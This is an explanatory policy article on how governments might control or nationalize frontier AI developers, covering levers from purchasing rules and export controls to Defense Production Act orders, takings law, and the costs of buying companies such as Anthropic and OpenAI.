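# Degrees of nationalization for frontier AI companies: from state ownership to purchasing rules and export controls

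## What nationalization means, and the steps short of it

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company's ownership to the state. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a United Nations study of investment law, traces the first major wave to the revolutions in Russia and Mexico and a second to decolonization after the Second World War. In the 2020s, people have again begun to discuss nationalization, now for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind and xAI, and their strongest rivals are Chinese.

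A government can get much of what it wants from a frontier AI company without owning it. It can attach conditions to its purchases, forbid the company to sell to certain customers, order the company to serve it first, or hold a special share that carries a veto. Each of these is a lever, meaning a single legal, contractual or financial means of influencing a company. Some writers call the accumulation of such levers "soft nationalization", though they disagree about what the phrase covers.

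### Why states want a say

Part of the reason is security. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) recounts reports that the US National Security Agency was meanwhile using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The essay argues that a developer who withholds a model on security grounds has already accepted the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can think its model is dangerous and still think it is a better judge than the government of who should have it.

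Another worry is that the systems may do harm nobody intended. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the present course will probably end in catastrophe. They contrast a "light-touch" world, where governments interfere little with private companies, with a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI. They have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world would stay stable, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to armies and economies. American officials have moved somewhat toward intervention. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the same administration reconsidering about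 a year later, after a new frontier model appeared.

Another argument for public ownership is the money it could raise. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state holds for its citizens. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that the proceeds would go first to direct payments and later to health care, education and housing. The Nation (2026) reports that he values the transfer at $7 trillion, but it calls money a fairly small part of the case for public stakes because AI may turn out to be a bubble.

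Which measure a state needs depends partly on its motive. A state that wants to share the wealth needs a claim on the company's profits or value. To keep a dangerous model off the market, it needs a say in the company's decisions, which non-voting shares don't provide.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

Economists have names for the two things that ownership usually bundles together. Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, whether by votes, vetoes, contract or law. Cash-flow rights are the claim to a share of its profits and value. An ordinary share carries both, but they come apart easily, and Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms* (1994), built a model on the separation. In it private shareholders own a fraction α of a firm's cash flow and the Treasury owns the remaining 1 − α. Who controls the firm's decisions is a separate matter. That yields four kinds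 of firm:

| | Treasury has the cash-flow rights | Private shareholders have the cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Politicians have the control rights** | State firm | Regulated firm |
| **Managers have the control rights** | Corporatized firm (state-owned, but run by its managers) | Private firm |

The top right cell already includes an AI case. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, using export control law, which did not require the government to own a share of the company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

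The arrangement in the bottom left cell has only been discussed so far. Fortune (2026) reported talks between the White House and AI companies about a voluntary handover of shares, whose returns would fund public purposes such as a dividend for every American household. The Sanders bill includes both rights. Security writer Bruce Schneier, who disagrees with the bill, separates its two aims in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*: voting shares and equal board representation to block harmful decisions, and a large share of the financial rewards.

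A state can also have more control over a company than its financial stake would give it. A golden share, for example, lets the state veto specified decisions, such as a takeover, however little of the company it owns. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, Bortolotti and Faccio (2008) studied 141 privatized companies in developed economies and counted golden shares separately from ordinary voting stakes.

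The private firms in the table are still subject to politics. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician wants the firm to do something costly, such as employing L unneeded workers at wage w, and can offer a net transfer T from the Treasury in return. The politician's payoff is B(L) − C(T) + b, where B is the political benefit of the extra jobs, C is the political cost of the subsidy and b is any bribe from the manager. The manager's payoff is απ + T − wL − b, where π is the firm's profit before all this. The bribe cancels when the two payoffs are added, and the joint payoff is greatest where B′(L) = w and C′(T) = 1. Neither condition contains α or depends on who holds control. So if the two sides can bargain and pay each other freely, ownership affects who pays whom but not how the firm behaves.

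Real bargaining is more constrained, and most of the paper concerns what happens when bribes or subsidies are limited. Still, the result is a useful reminder that a government can have bargaining power over AI developers without owning shares or issuing orders, if it can grant or withhold things they want, such as chips, electricity, building permits, and access to foreign markets.

### Hammond's degrees

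Samuel Hammond, an economist who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Fast Company in June 2026 that "there are different degrees of nationalization" (Ufberg, *What AI nationalization could really look like*). The most direct is the one "where you literally buy the company", which he thinks is implausible. A milder one is "nationalizing part of the upside" through a sovereign wealth fund. He finds that idea defensible but doesn't endorse the half stake, votes and board seats that Sanders wants. He considers a much more likely pathway to be purchasing rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House.

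In the table's terms, a wealth fund without votes gives the state only cash-flow rights, while the purchasing rules and export controls give it some control but no cash flow. Calling all of these policies degrees of one thing hides that control and cash flow are separate goals, and that a government could gain much of one without gaining any of the other.

Proposals for the state to take over AI companies differ mainly in what the owners would be paid. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should seize the companies without rescuing their owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier would nationalize the two companies only if they fail financially, and would then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. According to UNCTAD, international law lets states take property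 if they do so for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation, so outright confiscation would fail the compensation requirement.

### Cheng and Katzke's catalogue

The fullest inventory of the steps short of ownership is Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization*, published in August 2024, before most of these events. They were responding to predictions that Washington would merge the AI companies into a single state effort like the Manhattan Project. They define total nationalization as a government taking full ownership and control of a private industry or organization. They define soft nationalization as a wide set of policy levers that increase a government's control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry, and that may let the government reach its goals without full ownership. They expect the US government to use these levers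 one after another as its security concerns grow, with total nationalization as a last resort.

Their catalogue has thirteen sets of levers in four groups. Within each set the options run from mild to invasive.

| Group | Set of levers | Mild end | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight | Monitoring of key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
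| | Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| | Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of AI teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on research above a threshold |
| | Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| | Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | A state agency deciding every use |
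| | Computing power | Reports on chips and data centres | State ownership of computing clusters |
| Security and containment | Personnel | Security clearances | State employment, at the extreme by conscription |
| | Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of intellectual property |
| | Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Security audits by federal agencies |
| | Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in a federal agency's hands |
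| Finance | Shareholding | Minority stake of 10 to 25% | Purchase of the whole company |
| | Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Capped returns for investors |

Many of the entries have a precedent in another industry. The liaisons resemble the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at power plants, and the state-appointed executives are modeled on the government's 2008 intervention in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A precedent helps in judging feasibility because it means American law has at some time allowed the tool, though for a different kind of business.

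Cheng and Katzke then sketch three scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. In the scenario with low government control, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with huge upfront salaries. The US government responds by restricting the travel of key staff, posting liaisons in the companies and paying for joint research. In the medium-control scenario, set in 2029, intelligence suggests that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The government puts its own representatives on company boards, demands security clearances, restricts the sharing of research and requires permits for advanced chips. In the high-control scenario, set in 2035, a startup's vaccine software turns out to make targeted viruses easy to design. The government buys the startup at its current valuation, takes on its staff and bans similar private research.

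Ownership changes hands only in the last of these, and the company is a biotechnology startup, so the state doesn't own a frontier AI developer in any of them. All three begin with a security shock. Cheng and Katzke list profit caps and a windfall tax, but they treat economic stability as less relevant to the levers than security. That emphasis is now dated, because the proposal that drew the most attention in the 2026 debate was about sharing the wealth.

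### The levers on one scale

A shorter list will do for the means that governments have used on AI companies or come close to using. From the lightest hold on a company to the heaviest, they are:

1. **Conditions in civilian purchasing.** An agency buys a model only on its own terms, and the developer can turn down the sale.
2. **Military contracts.** The customer wants the model inside classified systems and may demand uses that the developer's own rules forbid.
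3. **Review before release.** Officials examine a new model before the public can use it, so far in the United States on a voluntary footing.
4. **Supply chain risk designation.** The government finds that a supplier endangers national-security systems and shuts it out of certain contracts.
5. **Export controls.** The state forbids a developer to supply certain countries or foreign persons, sometimes through a private notice to a single company.
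6. **Compulsory orders.** Under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, the president can put government orders first in line and direct industrial resources.
7. **Minority stakes, golden shares and board seats.** The state acquires rights inside the company, with or without a share of the profits.
8. **Full purchase or seizure.** The state owns the company and holds both kinds of right.

The levers are ordered by how hard they are to refuse and how far they reach into the company, but this order is a poor guide to the effect a lever will have in a particular case. An export control order took two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide, while a passive stake, two places higher in the order, might not change a company's behavior at all.

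An essay in the Cairo Review arranges similar measures in stages, by what the state gains. The first stage is visibility, through reporting and testing. The second is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over training runs, deployments and the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who holds them run it). The third is operational integration, with classified development and government priority in a crisis. Formal seizure is the most extreme step. The essay describes soft nationalization in the United States as "already underway".

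### Where regulation ends

Whether that is so depends on where soft nationalization begins, which Cheng and Katzke did not specify. They expected the line between regulation and nationalization to become hazy. A reader commented on the essay that government contracts and some kinds of oversight could not by themselves amount to soft nationalization, and that most American industries are subject to plenty of regulation without anyone using the term. One of the essay's writers agreed that the phrase "definitely breaks down on a case-by-case basis". The upper boundary is also unclear. The essay lists buying a whole company as a soft lever, although its own definition counts that as total nationalization.

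Other sources use these terms differently. In R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a free-market think tank's case against public ownership, "soft" nationalization means equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls the half stake that Sanders proposes partial nationalization, and welcomes it. Fortune's AI editor, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, applied "soft nationalization" to a threatened Defense Production Act order, which involves no shares. The label also matters politically, because people who would accept some monitoring may balk when they hear it called nationalization, as the same reader pointed out to Cheng and Katzke.

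One workable way to tell regulation from soft nationalization is to ask whether officials set rules for companies or make decisions for them. Requiring every developer to report security incidents is regulation, because each company still runs itself. When officials decide which customers a particular company may serve, or who sits on its board, they are doing part of its management's job. Soft nationalization would then be the accumulation of such decisions while ownership stays private, and no single purchase contract would qualify. The test is harder to apply when an industry has very few companies. A licensing law for frontier models may be written as a general rule but apply to only five or six companies, with officials ruling on each release.

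Investment treaties protect foreign investors against expropriation, which UNCTAD divides into two kinds. In direct expropriation, the state takes legal title or physically seizes property. In indirect expropriation, the owner keeps the title but loses control of the investment or all or nearly all of its value. Indirect expropriation can be "creeping", meaning that arbitrators add together a series of separate state acts, each tolerable alone. This resembles soft nationalization, but the threshold is much higher. Even a measure with effects as severe as expropriation usually requires no compensation if it is a good-faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate regulation in the public interest. A government could therefore take many decisions away from an AI company's managers before it owed a foreign shareholder compensation.

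## Buying or seizing a whole company

If the US government takes over a whole AI company, it has to pay for it. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". The public-use requirement rarely prevents a taking. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for a development plan because it counted economic development as a public use, and national security would be easier to justify. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can also be property, so the clause would probably protect model weights and training methods as well as data centres. The remaining questions are how much the government would owe and who has the authority to commit it to paying.

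### Purchase, statute or wartime possession

The friendliest route is a negotiated purchase. Congress would first have to appropriate the money and pass a law specifically allowing the purchase, because a federal agency may not otherwise acquire a corporation to do its work. The Treasury would then negotiate a price with the company's directors, who could block the purchase by refusing. If they agreed, they would put a merger to the shareholders. A majority of the votes would bind all shareholders, including those who voted no.

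A statute authorizing a taking removes that veto. Congress would name a company, or a class of companies, and order its shares or assets to pass to a federal agency on a given date. The owners could then contest little except the amount of compensation. When the government takes land, it often deposits its own estimate of the value, takes title at once and leaves a court to settle the final figure. Congress could write a similar procedure for shares, though it has not done so for AI. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as contingency planning. The essay also predicts that a direct takeover would raise questions of liability, intellectual property and antitrust that nobody could resolve quickly.

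In wartime the government can take possession of a business without becoming its owner, run it for a while and give it back, but it still owes compensation. In 1943 it seized most of the country's coal mines to end a strike. The managers of one small company, Pewee Coal, went on running their mine much as before. The Supreme Court held in 1951 that the seizure was still a taking of property, and the government had to pay Pewee $2,241.46 for losses caused by the government's operation of the mine. Some statutes still in force let the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a compulsory military order.

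All of these routes need authority from Congress because of a Supreme Court case from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the nation's steel mills. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government conceded that it had not met their conditions. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The president's role as commander in chief did not extend to taking domestic factories to keep them producing.

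Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorized the act, doubtful when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president defied Congress's wishes, as Truman had. Congress has never voted on seizing AI companies, so a president who seized one might argue that the case fell into the doubtful category. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, would have allowed some emergency action where Congress had laid down no procedure. That is a weak basis for seizing a company worth over a trillion dollars. A more practical worry is that a court might rule too late. The government lost the steel case about eight weeks after the seizure and returned the mills. If officials copied a developer's weights in a similar period, returning the company would not undo the copying.

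### What a court would make the government pay

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. The difficult part of valuing a business is its going-concern value, which is what its customers, reputation and ongoing operations add to the worth of its buildings and machines. When the government takes a shop to build a road, it generally pays for the building but not the business, on the theory that the shopkeeper can reopen elsewhere.

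*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) concerned the temporary seizure of a whole business. In 1942 the Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, kept most of the employees, and held the plant until 1946. The family had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus about $46,000 for damage to the plant and machinery, but nothing for customers lost in the meantime. The Supreme Court sent the case back by five votes to four. The Court held that because the Army had taken over the whole operation and left the owners no way to continue it, the government also had to pay for the lost value of the "trade routes", in effect the lists of regular customers. But it limited this to value that can pass from one owner to another.

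That limit matters for a company whose value depends largely on what its researchers know. If Congress took an AI developer's assets, government lawyers could argue that much of the going-concern value was never the company's to transfer, because it belonged to people who were free to leave. That argument would be much weaker if Congress took the shares, because the share price already reflects investors' knowledge that staff can resign.

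### The price in numbers

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion and implies about 18 billion shares. On December 3 they traded at $122.14, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

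OpenAI's value is harder to estimate because its shares don't trade publicly. A funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion. By December it was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, reduced from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The table uses the $1.25 trillion target, although investors may not have bought shares at that valuation. For comparison, the federal government spent about $7.0 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year.

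| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first close | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.00 trillion | 43% |
| Anthropic's price on December 3 | $2.20 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.45 trillion | 49% |
| The same, plus a 30% premium | $2.86 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $4.49 trillion | 64% |

The last row includes the premium that buyers usually pay to acquire an entire listed company, typically about 30%. At the December price, Anthropic alone would cost more than all the spending Congress votes on each year, including defence (a little under $2 trillion in total). If the Treasury borrowed the $3.45 trillion at 4%, the interest would be about $138 billion a year. That sum would buy only two companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and xAI is part of SpaceX, so the government would have to separate each from its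 parent or buy the parent too.

The government would own something valuable after a purchase, so the price isn't spending in the ordinary sense. It would also acquire Anthropic's cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, counts $131 billion on hand before the listing. Anthropic then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The total is about $249 billion, or 11% of the December market value. Most of the rest is going-concern value, a highly speculative bet on future profits. The government would also inherit Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

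The valuation date could affect the compensation as much as the legal arguments do. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By December 3, less than two weeks later, the value of the whole company had risen by about $870 billion. Talk of a takeover would also move the price. For land, federal policy is to disregard any change in value caused by the public project, because otherwise the government could announce a motorway and then buy the affected houses at a reduced price. Shareholders would surely ask for the same treatment if rumours of nationalization had depressed the stock, but expert witnesses could argue for years over how much of the fall in such a volatile stock the rumours had caused.

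### Why ordinary shares do not buy control

In principle the government could avoid all of this and buy Anthropic's shares on the market, if Congress gave it the money. It would end up owning most of the company's profits without being able to tell the company what to do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
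|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

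The record-breaking public offering sold 1.127 billion Class A shares, only about 6% of the company, but that percentage hardly matters for control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, however many exist, so new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. The founders' majority lets them fill the board seats that the trust doesn't. The trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, picks most of the board; before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven seats, of which the trust elected four.

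A government that bought every Class A and Class N share would have an owner's cash-flow rights but only the control rights of a large minority shareholder. It could wait for the founders to leave, since their special share lapses once the holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. But the trust's share has no expiry date, and according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' exit would split the board into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers. A disagreement among the founders would help the government more, because when most of them cannot agree, their share votes in line with the Class A votes, most of which the government would hold.

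A friendly deal therefore needs the founders' support in the shareholder vote and the support of the trust's directors on the board. Pressure from other shareholders might not move either group. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit and have more room than most to reject a high offer. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so a buyer may also have to win over the employees.

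A statute could override this arrangement by taking every class of share. Congress might instead take only the founders' share and the trust's share, which together carry control over nearly every decision. Neither has any claim on profits, so they can't be valued from income. A court might still value them highly because buyers pay for control, and the other shareholders might claim compensation for damage to their own holdings. It is very hard to predict how a court would rule on these questions.

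### What a taking cannot reach

Even if the government owned every share of a company, the company's employees could still resign, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. Conscription is the one serious exception, and Cheng and Katzke reasonably put it at the far end of their scale. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so researchers who left could join another developer the next day.

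In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, argues that most attempts to coerce a developer would fail because much of what keeps it at the front is tacit knowledge, such as which training experiments to trust, why a run went wrong, and who can fix it. Most of this isn't written down, so the government can't confiscate it. Many of the senior people are also hard to retain with money, because they are already rich and joined for the mission or the interest of the work. In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The safety researchers leave first, reorganizations slow down everyone else, and investors mark down the company. By the time the government rescues it in return for board seats, the best models are coming from somewhere else.

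This scenario is speculative, and each step could go differently. The essay's closest thing to a test is Meta, which hired star researchers from rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but still hadn't caught up when jhallard was writing in 2026. That suggests a team is worth more than its individual members, and that breaking one up would destroy some of that value. But Meta was assembling a new group, whereas a nationalized company would start with a working one, and some of its staff might prefer public ownership.

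Jhallard also expects the staff's bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one with fifteen executives overseeing automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. The companies are trying to automate their research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves the next AI.

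Resignations would severely set back a government that wants the company to build the best model next year. The government could still take this year's model off the market without those employees, as long as it controlled the weights and could shut the model down. But the people who left could build another model elsewhere, so a government that wanted to stop a line of research would have to regulate the whole industry, whether or not it owned one company.

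### The railways and General Motors

The United States has taken over very large businesses before. In December 1917, with freight piling up behind the Atlantic ports, President Wilson took possession of the railways under a 1916 law that permitted this in wartime. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran them as a single system. In March 1918 Congress set the rent: each railway would receive its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917, or roughly $900 million a year for the industry. McAdoo raised wages, increased freight rates by about a quarter, and ordered some 100,000 freight cars and 1,930 locomotives. The government returned the railways on March 1, 1920, having spent about $1.1 billion more than it took in over 26 months. Rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership under the Plumb Plan, but Congress rejected it.

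The railway rent would be a poor guide for an AI company because its formula was based on past earnings, which was reasonable for a mature industry. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is about $7.4 billion a year in adjusted operating profit, and a three-year average would be much lower. A 5% return on the December market value would be $110 billion a year. The owners would cite *Kimball Laundry* and ask for the market rent, and a judge would probably set the rent much closer to their figure than to the railway one. Temporary possession of a fast-growing company could cost more each year than many permanent purchases.

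The US government was able to buy most of General Motors cheaply because the company had failed. Government loans kept GM running through the first months of 2009, and in March the White House pushed out its chief executive, Rick Wagoner. In June GM filed for bankruptcy. A new company bought the parts worth keeping, and the old shareholders got nothing. The US Treasury, which put in a total of $49.5 billion, received 60.8% of the new company's common stock, along with some debt and preferred shares. The governments of Canada and Ontario, a health fund for retired workers, and the old company's bondholders got the rest of the common stock. The Treasury stayed out of day-to-day management and sold its last shares in December 2013. It recovered about $39 billion, so the rescue cost it about $10.5 billion.

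In GM's 2009 bankruptcy, nobody had to argue about fair market value, because the court supervised the sale and there was no other serious buyer. The workers mostly stayed, since few other carmakers were hiring. Bruce Schneier would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic in a similar situation, after a financial collapse. The $49.5 billion that went into GM is a little over 2% of Anthropic's market value in December 2026, so a state would pay far less if it could wait for a crash. But after a crash, the researchers might leave before the state took over.

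### A developer that the state owns today

A government can avoid the purchase price by founding the company itself. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, cloud services, AI models and applications. The oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% on November 1, 2026, and the fund kept 51% (Blake, 2026, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*). Aramco contributed about $2.6 billion in cash in 2026, plus AI and digital assets of undisclosed value. Since the Saudi government and its fund own nearly all of Aramco, the state holds the control rights over HUMAIN and almost all of the cash-flow rights.

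HUMAIN is developing ALLaM, a large language model for Arabic that handles other media as well as text, and aims for 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. ALLaM is not among the world's most capable general models, so HUMAIN is state-owned but not a frontier developer. State ownership gives the Saudi government a model that no foreign company can withdraw, but governments in the region still go to American companies for the strongest models. According to Blake, the day after the Aramco deal closed, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's G42 signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models into government agencies, businesses and schools in the United Arab Emirates.

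### The case for taking over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state control of frontier AI in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. One chapter, "The Project", predicts that the US government will be running some kind of programme to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. It is a forecast as much as a recommendation. Aschenbrenner expects such systems to decide wars, and finds it absurd that a government would leave such an important weapon to a startup. He also argues that a private company can't protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, he expects that someone will have to make grave decisions about safety within weeks, including whether to give up part of a lead over China to be more careful. He would sooner trust a public chain of command, accountable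 to courts and voters, than a chief executive and a board.

The Project needn't involve buying a company. Aschenbrenner imagines that it could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with a large defence contractor, or a joint venture among cloud companies, AI developers and the government, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. This would avoid the multi-trillion-dollar cost of a purchase but leave the government dependent on the companies' cooperation. Much of the case for public command therefore depends on contract terms that nobody has written.

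A weakness in the argument is that it treats the state as a safer holder of power than a company. Companies can at least check one another, and a government can check them through regulation. If one government project holds the only superhuman system, the courts and elections that Aschenbrenner relies on would have to restrain an executive who alone controls such a system. Supporters can reply that a company in the same position would face even fewer restraints. That is true if a single company pulls far ahead, but much less clear if several stay close together.

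Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalization from the left. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on October 30, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold. It notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and still works there. Ackerman writes that the public can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or inflating a bubble with frightening forecasts. Either would be a reason not to trust the present owners, but the remedies differ. Fraud is a matter for prosecutors and securities regulators, while an extinction machine would be just as dangerous under a federal agency unless the agency stopped building it.

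Ackerman is less fair about a bill that Anthropic drafted. Under the draft, regulators could block a model's release if its level of danger reached a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats these thresholds as the amount of harm that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to do. Even if the thresholds are far too high, they don't amount to permission for smaller harms.

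A third proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), is for a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments to carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites. Belfield thinks it could be more legitimate than a project run by one company or one state, and less likely to provoke rivals. Members would join partly to get access to advanced chips. They would first agree on a pilot project, then increase investment as results come in. The partnership would absorb the remaining frontier projects later, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

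Belfield argued partly from cost, estimating that by 2030 the largest training runs would need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which would put them out of reach of almost any company. Two years later a single company raised about $118 billion in one listing and had already committed several times that sum to computing power. The frontier developers can apparently fund themselves for now, so a public partnership would have to offer them something other than money, such as chips, electricity or legal protection. If they declined, the partners would again have to pay market value for them, and the companies have become much more expensive since 2024.

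## Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

A government can try to direct an AI company without buying it. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War, lets the president give orders to private firms for national defence. A president who relied on it would start from a much stronger legal position than Truman did in the steel case, which he lost because no act of Congress authorised his seizure of the mills.

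The original Act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three in 1953 and let the others expire, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The Act therefore no longer lets the president take over a company, but it still gives the government several ways to direct or pay one.

| Part | What the government issues | What the company must do | What the company gets |
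|---|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | A contract or purchase order with a priority rating | Accept it and fill it ahead of other work | The contract price |
| Title I, allocation | An order that reserves, directs or caps the use of materials, services or facilities | Obey it | Whatever its remaining customers pay |
| Title III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies | Nothing, unless it signs a deal | Money or a guaranteed buyer |
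| Title VII, information | A demand for reports or records | Answer it | Nothing |
| Title VII, voluntary agreements | An invitation to cooperate with competitors under federal supervision | Nothing, since joining is optional | A defence against antitrust claims |

### How each part works

A priority-rated order is a purchase order that also carries a rating, a required delivery date and a statement that the buyer is using the Act. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 of them a year. A DX rating outranks a DO rating, and both outrank ordinary commercial orders. The company must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, and it may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated work. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A large AI developer could easily pay the fine, but the risk of prison would deter its executives.

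Allocation goes further, because it lets officials decide who gets a scarce good. Commerce Department regulations allow them to make a company reserve capacity for rated orders, to require it to take or stop an action, or to limit how much is available for a particular use. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) also counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But he cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had little occasion to decide its limits.

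Title III relies on financial incentives. In a purchase commitment, for instance, the government promises to buy a certain amount of a product so that a company can justify building the factory. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that officials must notify Congress of loans or guarantees totalling over $50 million. Purchases and subsidies above that amount need an act of Congress, though the president can waive many of these limits in an emergency. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since the 2020 fiscal year. Most recently, the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidize favoured industries under an ever wider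 definition of national defence.

Title VII lets officials demand reports and inspect records, with criminal penalties for refusal. It also allows voluntary agreements, which let competitors make joint plans that might otherwise break antitrust law. If the government sponsored one, AI developers could in principle use it to share information about attacks on their systems.

### What is in force in December 2026

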